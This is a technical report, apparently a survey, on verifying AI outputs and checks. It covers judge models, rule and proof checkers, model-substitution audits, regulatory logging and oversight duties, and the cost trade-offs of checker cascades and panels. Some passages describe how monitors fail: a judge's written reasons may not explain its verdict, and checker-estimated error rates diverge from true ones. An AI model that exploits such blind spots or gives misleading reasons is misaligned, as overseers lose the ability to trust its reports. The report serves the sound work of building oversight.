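| Judge model | Full prompt, exact model version, full response | What the judge received and wrote |
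| Small checking model | Weights, claim, passage, score, threshold | That the same input still gives the same score |
| Rule | Version of the code, all inputs, any facts it looked up | Which condition decided the verdict |
| SMT solver | Original text, formulas, solver version, rules used | That the verdict follows from the formulas |
| Proof checker | Statement, proof, versions of the checker and libraries | That the statement has a valid proof |

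A language-model judge leaves the record that is easiest to read, but also easiest to misread, because the stated reason may not explain the verdict. Suppose a judge fails a reply and writes that it "offers the customer no alternative". That may be true of the reply, but the judge may have failed it because it was short. A reviewer could test this by adding padding that offers no alternative. If the longer reply passes, the written reason was at best incomplete. Such tests need access to the same model, so the operator should run them while it is still available.

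A language-model judge that reasons before giving its verdict may not leave a full record of that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, omits the text of its reasoning from the response by default. An operator can request a summary, but it may omit the step that a reviewer later needs.

A small model's score is easier to reproduce if the shop has kept the weights, but it doesn't include a reason. Rules and solvers give a specific reason. For the laptop, the solver's record would contain the 30-day rule and the two facts that conflict with it, which a reviewer can check by hand. The reviewer also needs the original conversation, because the formulas don't show whether "days" was given the right value. ARc's findings list the rules involved, and the shop would have to store the findings with the version of the policy in force that day.

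A reviewer of a formal proof doesn't have to trust the organisation that produced it. Anyone with enough computing power can check the Riemann proof without asking Anthropic for access. But the proof file doesn't record who compared the formal statement with the intended claim, or what they looked at, so someone has to write that down separately.

### Proving which model gave a verdict

A record can also be false. A bank might pay a contractor to check letters with an expensive judge, and the contractor might use a cheaper one and keep the difference. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes a way to detect this without repeating all the work. An auditor gives the model named in the record the original prompt and the first part of the recorded response, and has it write the next part. If the new text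 differs from the record, the auditor rejects the response.

In their test, writing a complete response of 792 tokens took 32.13 seconds, while rechecking the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds. Several auditors can each check a few randomly chosen segments. With *k* segments, *f* of them false, *r* checked by each auditor and *q* auditors:

chance of detection = 1 − [C(*k* − *f*, *r*) / C(*k*, *r*)]^*q*

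Here C(*k*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* segments from *k*. If 2 of 20 segments are false and each auditor checks 2, five auditors have a 66% chance of finding at least one false segment, and ten have an 89% chance. A contractor who replaced the whole response would be much easier to catch because every segment would be false.

The method works only if the auditor's hardware and software are identical to the contractor's. Even then, an honest response might fail the audit. The contractor's model wrote its first 742 tokens one at a time, but the auditor's model reads them all at once as part of the prompt. Xin and colleagues point out that this can group the additions differently and so change the rounding. Software that always adds in the same order would remove the problem. A match would still show only that the named model wrote the verdict, not that the verdict is correct.

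### Evidence files for matters of judgment

Some requirements can't be written as rules or formulas, but a program can still check the record of how an AI agent judged them. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026), a software developer at Amazon gives the example of a warning that must appear prominently on every relevant form. No formula defines "prominent", so an AI agent has to decide whether the warning qualifies. It then writes an evidence file that lists the inputs it used and explains its conclusion.

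An automatic test runs after every change to the software. It fails if an evidence file is missing or if any of the listed inputs has changed since the agent wrote the file. The agent then has to reconsider its decision. The test takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same files, but it can't assess the explanation. Other agents can reread old files later, and a better model may notice something the first one missed. Matsakis calls this gradual improvement a ratchet.

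The shop could use the same idea to check whether its assistant explains refusals considerately. Each evidence file would contain a set of standard refusals, the instructions given to the assistant, the grading criteria and the judge's reasons. If someone edited the assistant's instructions, the test would fail until a judge had graded new refusals.

An agent might leave out an input that should have changed its conclusion. Habeas Codicem, a small experimental tool built by Matsakis, reduces this risk by requiring the agent to include in the file any function or test that a programmer has labelled as belonging to the requirement. Nobody has yet measured how many errors this prevents. The method lets a reviewer see what the agent says it looked at and which judgments are out of date, but a judgment can still be wrong.

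### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. An assistant that answers questions about laptop returns would not normally be high-risk. The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the first date.

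Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A hosted judge can become unavailable after 60 days' notice, so an organisation may still have the judge's verdicts after it can no longer rerun the judge.

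Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They have to be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They also have to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output. An automatic checker can help them by flagging doubtful cases, but it can't replace them.

The Act doesn't require any particular checking method. A provider could use a judge, a rule or a proof, provided the whole system meets the requirements. Article 15 calls for appropriate accuracy and consistent performance, but it doesn't require a checker to return the same verdict every time. The general logging duty doesn't specify whether a log must include a checker's reasons. A rejected output would probably count as an event worth recording, because it may reveal a risk.

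### Model-risk guidance for US banks

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their guidance on the use of models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates.

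The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so it doesn't cover a judge model that writes its verdict. It also excludes deterministic rule-based software, unless the software's design or use rests on statistical, economic or financial theories. It covers other AI models, probably including a small checking model that returns only a score. A model like ThinknCheck, which writes a reason before its verdict, is harder to classify.

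The Federal Reserve recommends that banks validate the models it covers before first use, compare their outputs with real outcomes, and continue to monitor them. Independent experts with enough standing to get changes made should examine the model critically. A bank should validate a model it buys even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. For a small checking model, this would mean testing it on labelled examples from the bank's own documents and repeating the test as those documents change.

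The guidance doesn't mention formal proofs. A solver that applies exact rules would probably count as deterministic software, but a service like ARc also uses language models to translate the text, and the guidance doesn't explain how to treat such a combination. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

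Excluding generative AI doesn't leave banks free to use judge models carelessly, since the Federal Reserve expects a bank's own risk management to decide on suitable controls. The agencies also plan to ask for information about how banks use generative AI and agents, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

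### Proofs and tools in aviation

Aviation has had detailed rules for this kind of evidence since 2011. American and European authorities accept a standard called DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is safe enough. It sets objectives for developers, with more for software whose failure could cause a crash.

A supplement, DO-333, allows developers to use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The formal notation must have a precise meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it may not. Developers must also justify every assumption. Proofs can't replace all testing, because some tests have to show that the program works on the aircraft's actual computer. A mathematical model of the processor might be wrong, as with the proofs about RISC-V and x86 programs.

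If a tool replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output, developers also have to qualify it, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its purpose. A companion document, DO-330, sets five levels of qualification. The strictest applies to tools that could put an error into the most critical software. A tool that can only fail to detect an error gets one of the two least strict levels, depending on how critical the software is and whether developers use the tool's results to skip other work.

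These rules suit AI-written proofs well. If a model writes a proof and a qualified proof checker verifies it, developers arguably don't need to qualify the model, because they don't rely on its unverified output. They would still have to show that the proven statement expresses the software's requirements. Ordinary tests and fixed rules also fit the standard, because it was developed around them.

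The 2011 documents don't mention language models, so they neither approve nor prohibit a judge. A judge would be hard to qualify, because even the lowest level of qualification requires developers to state what the tool should do and show that it does so in the environment where they use it. A hosted model may change under the same name, and nobody can state exactly which errors it will detect. Developers could still use an unqualified judge to look for faults if they also carried out every required review and test.

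## Choosing and combining checks by the cost of an error

Aviation standards require more evidence for software whose failure could cause a crash. The operator of an ordinary AI system can apply the same idea by comparing the cost of a check with the financial losses it prevents.

### The expected cost per output

Suppose a person reviews every output that the checker flags and finds all the errors among them. Let *c* be the price of one check, *L* the loss from a wrong output that gets through, and *r* the cost of one review. With *b*, *a* and *f* as before (base rate, false-acceptance rate and false-alarm rate):

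expected cost = *c* + *baL* + [*b*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]*r*

The term *baL* is the share of outputs that are wrong and accepted, multiplied by the loss from each one. The expression in square brackets is the share of outputs flagged.

On the policy questions that An and colleagues used, the logic-based service ARc had a false-acceptance rate of 1.8% and a false-alarm rate of 85.1%. A judge model with extended thinking had rates of 8.8% and 45.0%. If 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, ARc accepts 0.9 wrong answers and flags 857 answers, while the judge accepts 4.4 and flags 473. At $5 per review (six minutes at $50 an hour), reviewing the flagged answers costs $4,285 for ARc and $2,365 for the judge, excluding the price of the checks.

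Using ARc instead of the judge adds $1,920 in review costs and prevents 3.5 more wrong approvals, so it saves money only if each wrong approval costs more than about $550.

The operator can also release every answer unchecked or have a person read them all. If an error costs less than about $52, releasing everything is cheapest, because reviewing even the answers the judge flags costs more than the errors this prevents. If an error costs more than about $790, having a person read everything is cheapest. About 0.6% of the answers ARc accepts are wrong, so at $790 per error, releasing one unread carries an expected cost of about $5, the same as a review.

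These limits change considerably with the base rate. The table gives the range of losses per error for which each choice is cheapest.

| Share of answers wrong | Release everything | Judge | ARc | Person reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below $250 | $250 to $2,840 | $2,840 to $4,100 | above $4,100 |
| 5% | below $52 | $52 to $550 | $550 to $790 | above $790 |
| 20% | below $15 | $15 to $120 | $120 to $170 | above $170 |

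ARc is the cheapest choice only for a narrow range of error costs, and that range could easily disappear. If ARc had accepted 14 wrong answers in the experiment instead of 10, its false-acceptance rate would have been 2.5%, and it would never be the cheapest choice at a base rate of 5%. Having people vet the rules could widen the range. On the airline policy, vetting lowered ARc's false-alarm rate to 55%. With that rate and the same 1.8% false-acceptance rate, ARc would be cheapest when an error costs between about $135 and $2,400.

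Vetting must be paid for in advance, so its cost per answer depends on how many answers the service checks. Reading a large rule set for 49 hours at $50 an hour costs $2,450. That adds about 25 cents per answer if the service checks 10,000 answers, but $24.50 if it checks only 100.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error in the outputs they check. If they miss a fifth of them, all the dollar limits in the table rise by a quarter, because each review prevents less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review is rational when the consequences of a missed fault seem remote, and that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more work. ARc's flags would be especially tempting to skim, since only one in 17 would be right, compared with one in ten of the judge's. At six minutes each, ARc's flags would also take 86 hours to review,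 compared with 47 for the judge's.

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) apply similar reasoning to choosing the model that answers the questions. They put a dollar value on mistakes, delays and unanswered questions. On difficult mathematics problems, reasoning models were worth their higher price once a mistake cost more than one cent. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that for meaningful work, operators should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors cost far more than running it.

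### Comparing checkers at equal coverage

A checker can lower its false-acceptance rate by accepting fewer answers. Suppose the shop uses the judge with extended thinking but discards a random 73% of its acceptances. The judge then passes only 14.9% of correct answers, the same as ARc, and its false-acceptance rate falls from 8.8% to 2.4%. ARc's rate is 1.8%, so most of the difference between the two checkers' false-acceptance rates comes from how many answers they accept. If the shop discarded the judge's least confident acceptances instead of random ones, the judge might do as well as ARc or better.

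A fair comparison therefore requires equal coverage, meaning that the checkers release the same share of answers. If a judge gives a confidence score, the tester can rank the answers by that score and release only as many as the other checker does.

*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare a rule-based gate with judge models. The paper is about simulators, programs that a language model writes to imitate a process such as handling loan applications. People use a simulator to predict what would happen if something changed, and they usually check it by testing whether it can reproduce recorded history.

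One simulator passed that check perfectly although it assumed that every applicant takes one day to complete a form. All the applicants in the records had taken exactly one day, so the assumption made no difference. But for a hypothetical applicant who finished in one second, the simulator gave a completion time a day late.

The rule-based gate, Vouch, looks for such faults by running small experiments. A language model turns the question into a structured change, and code checks that the change makes sense and that the simulator reproduces the history. Vouch then makes a similar change to another case, for example adding an hour to another applicant's form. The test passes only if that case's results change and everything that happened earlier stays the same. Vouch releases the answer only if at least one relevant test passes and none fails.

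Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 wrote 62 simulators, which gave 6,352 answers, 277 of them wrong. The history check accepted 207 of the wrong answers and Vouch accepted 5. Vouch's false-acceptance rate was therefore 1.8%, the same as ARc's, but its false-alarm rate was only 7.1%.

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues compared Vouch with three judges based on Claude Haiku 5.5, each on its own set of answers. The table gives the wrong answers among those released, with each judge limited to as many answers as Vouch released.

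| Judge | Answers in the set | Wrong answers released by the judge | Wrong answers released by Vouch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code, the records and one answer | 2,028 | 20 (1.1%) | 3 (0.2%) |
| Gives one verdict on the simulator for each recorded run | 6,352 | 196 (3.5%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| Can also run the simulator | 679 | 8 (1.4%) | 0 |

The judge that could run the simulator did so for only 42% of the answers and judged the rest by reading them. Each answer cost $0.0038 and took about 25 seconds to check. Vouch needed only the model call that interprets the question and an average of 1.5 extra simulator runs.

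The result may not hold for judges stronger than Haiku. On samples of 32 to 101 answers with at most four errors, Vouch tied with Sonnet and three open models. When Sonnet set the number of answers to accept, it accepted 94% of the 101 answers in its sample without an error, while Vouch accepted 84%.

Nearly all of Vouch's advantage over the history check came from one of the three systems used to build the simulators. The researchers also wrote the tests for each kind of change by hand, and their documents listed every random value used in the process, which a real business wouldn't know. When they added one worker to a process, none of the old simulators could reproduce the new history, so Vouch released nothing. A simpler check, which accepted an answer only if Haiku reached the same one by reading the document, still released 47% of the answers, none of them wrong.

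### Cascades

An operator can also combine checkers in a cascade, like the reference checker that sent its undecided entries to a language model. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) has a decision model screen work before a language model reviews it. According to the paper, this saves money when the first check costs less than the second check's price times the share of outputs that no longer need the second check. If the second check costs 10 cents and the first settles 60% of outputs, the first saves money at any price below 6 cents.

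A cascade can save money even if one stage is useless. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example with three stages that cost 1, 2 and 100 units. The first stage never accepts anything, and the second accepts 99% of what it receives. The average cost is 1 + 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 4, which is 25 times cheaper than always using the last stage. Removing the first stage would lower the average to 3. An operator should therefore compare the cost of the whole cascade with and without each stage, and repeat the comparison as acceptance rates change.

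Adding a stage also changes the error rates. As with the probes that screen for harmful content, errors that the first check accepts never reach the second:

false acceptances of the cascade = *a*₁ + *ua*₂

Here *a*₁ is the first check's false-acceptance rate, *u* is the share of wrong outputs it passes to the second check, and *a*₂ is the second check's false-acceptance rate on those. With *a*₁ = 5%, *u* = 20% and *a*₂ = 10%, the cascade accepts 7% of wrong outputs. A perfect second check would only lower this to 5%. An operator who needs a lower rate can require both checks to accept an output, but then a false alarm from either check holds up a correct output.

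Two checkers with equal accuracy can still form a useful cascade if they make different mistakes. According to do Rosario and Atef, comparing only their accuracy doesn't show this, so operators should look at which items each checker gets wrong.

In another kind of cascade, a cheap model answers every question and a stronger model checks the answers and replaces those it rejects. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems with known answers, which were hidden from the checker. With the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the checker, the false-acceptance rate on hard problems was 42%. GPT-4.1 lowered the rate to about 5% but rejected 46% of the answers, and the expensive model had to handle those questions.

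Rajput and colleagues conclude that an operator with a fixed checker can't have both few false acceptances and low cost. However, 39% of the cheap model's answers were wrong, so most of the rejections were justified. Judging from the rates, GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected about 15% of the correct answers. The cascade saved so little mainly because the cheap model made so many errors.

Training the cheap model on the checker's corrections was meant to improve it but made it worse. During one training run, the error rate estimated from the checker's verdicts stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single run with older models, but the gap is a good reason to have people grade a sample of the accepted answers.

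### Why extra judges may add little

If three judges each accept 10% of wrong outputs and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.1% of them (0.1³). If half of each judge's errors are instead on outputs that every judge wrongly accepts, all three will accept about 5% of wrong outputs, 50 times as many, even though each judge still accepts 10%.

On the policy questions, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge without extended thinking accepted 6.3% of the wrong answers. Requiring three judges to agree lowered this only to 5.4%. If the three judges had the same error rate but made their errors independently, they would all have accepted about 0.03%.

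Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each pair of sentences. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

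effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

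Many of these pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the judges to reason first increased the correlation between their errors.

A panel can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it beat each of its members. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a different model helped more than adding another prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference between families. An operator can calculate the number of effective votes from a few hundred labelled outputs before paying for a larger panel. The same labels also show which judge is best,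 which may make the panel unnecessary.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used published verdicts from eight judge models to examine when repeated judging helps. It compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict of nine such calls. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to the MATH-500 problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer as correct.

| MATH-500 | One call | Majority of nine |
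|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Correct answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |

Voting makes an accepted answer less likely to be correct if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Here the factors were 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for correct ones, so the eight extra calls did not help. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. When a system generated 64 answers to a question and submitted one that the judges had accepted, nine calls per answer raised its success rate by 4.8 points. An operator therefore has to test a panel on the outputs it will judge.

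### Stronger models and fixed checks

Iyengar also found that wrong programs from stronger models passed fixed tests more often. The data came from HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose original tests miss some errors that a later, larger set catches. Among programs that failed the larger set, the original tests accepted 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The pattern held almost without exception across 17 models. A likely reason is that wrong programs from weak models often fail on ordinary inputs, while those from strong models fail only on unusual inputs that the tests don't include.

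Rajput and colleagues saw the same pattern with a judge. As they increased the size of the model answering school mathematics problems from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the same judge's false-acceptance rate rose from 12% to 55%.

A stronger model also makes fewer errors, so the total number that checks miss can rise or fall. If an upgrade lowers the share of wrong programs from 50% to 10% but raises the tests' false-acceptance rate from 1.5% to 31%, the share of all programs that are wrong and accepted rises from 0.75% to 3.1%. Iyengar's experiments used older models and public data, but any operator should measure a checker's error rates again whenever they change the model it checks.

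Adjusting the threshold may be enough for checkers that return a score. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of that model's correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. A fixed set of tests has no such threshold, so programmers have to write more tests.

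### How much can exact checks cover?

Some developers want exact checks wherever a question has an exact answer. *COVE* (Shrivastava and Aditya, 2026) argues that ordinary code is easier to trust and debug than a second model, and cheap enough to run on every output. Using a judge to compare two dates adds cost and random variation without any benefit.

*DATUM* (Wang, 2026) extends this approach to questions about maps. A language model translates the question and the reasoning into precise statements, and fixed rules check them against the data. On 585 questions, DATUM scored 0.95 out of 1 for detecting wrong conclusions, while judge models and related methods scored 0.44 to 0.81. But DATUM's score covers only the 87% of cases it decided, and a judge allowed to skip its least certain cases might also have scored higher.

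Critics reply that exact checks cover only the easy part of what matters. Rajput and colleagues anticipate the suggestion to "just use the deterministic verifier" and answer that they are studying tasks for which none exists, such as checking long factual texts and judging the quality of code reviews. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that even where rules are possible, complex policies still need a lot of human vetting.

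One of Wang's examples shows both a strength and a limit of DATUM. A question asks in which direction Copenhagen's Little Mermaid statue lies from the central station, and offers only north, south, east and west. The compass bearing is 44.0°, just inside the northern sector, so "north" is right. But the difference in longitude is larger than the difference in latitude, so "east" is right on a map that plots degrees of both at the same scale. DATUM reports that the answer depends on the interpretation, while none of the judges detected the ambiguity. DATUM can detect it only because someone listed both meanings of direction in advance, and it would miss an ambiguity that nobody had listed.

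The disagreement is partly about how much of the loss comes from errors that a rule can detect. Suppose that of 100 wrong replies from the shop's assistant, 60 state a wrong price or deadline and cost $50 each, while 40 are only unhelpful and cost $5 each. Rules that caught all 60 would leave a false-acceptance rate of 40% but would prevent $3,000 of the $3,200 in losses. For a medical chatbot, by contrast, code can check an appointment date, but no simple rule can detect a failure to recommend urgent care, which may be the most harmful error.

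Even the strongest supporters of exact checks need another method for the second kind of error. Leaving date comparisons to exact checks lets a language-model judge focus on that kind. When errors are rare, though, Kim and colleagues consider language-model checks of references worthwhile only if a person reviews the flags.

### Low, middle and high stakes

**Low stakes.** Suppose an online shop uses a model to summarise customer reviews. An unsupported sentence costs the shop $1 in goodwill, and deleting a good sentence costs it 5 cents. Reviewing a flagged sentence costs $5, more than the error itself, so the shop deletes every flagged sentence automatically. With the error rates and prices from Do Rosario and Atef's comparison and a base rate of 5%, the cheap decision model JEV saves about $30 per 1,000 sentences and GPT-6 Astra about $21. GPT-6 Astra catches more errors, but its price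 and extra false alarms outweigh that benefit. It becomes the better choice once an unsupported sentence costs more than about $2.90.

The stakes are moderate when the shop's assistant decides whether customers may return a laptop, because a wrong approval costs $300. If 5% of decisions are wrong and each human review costs $5, the average cost per decision is $3.69 with the judge using extended thinking, $4.56 with ARc, $5 if a person reviews everything, and $15 with no check. The shop can lower the cost further by first comparing the delivery date in its records with the 30-day limit. If this rule settles 70% of cases correctly and the remaining cases have the same error rate, using the judge only for those cases lowers the average to about $1.11.

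**High stakes.** Suppose a company's agent pays supplier invoices, 1% of its proposed payments are wrong, and each error costs $50,000. Without a check, the expected loss is $500 per payment. If a person reviews every payment for $5 and misses 10% of the errors, the expected cost falls to $55. If a policy engine also compares the amount and account number with the purchase order and blocks 90% of the wrong payments before the review, the expected cost falls to about $10, or $30 if the remaining errors are harder to spot and the reviewer misses half of them.

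The company shouldn't skip the review just because an automatic check has approved a payment. With ARc's error rates, about one approved payment in 800 would still be wrong, so the expected loss would be about $61 per approved payment. A judge model can still help the reviewer by pointing out suspicious details.
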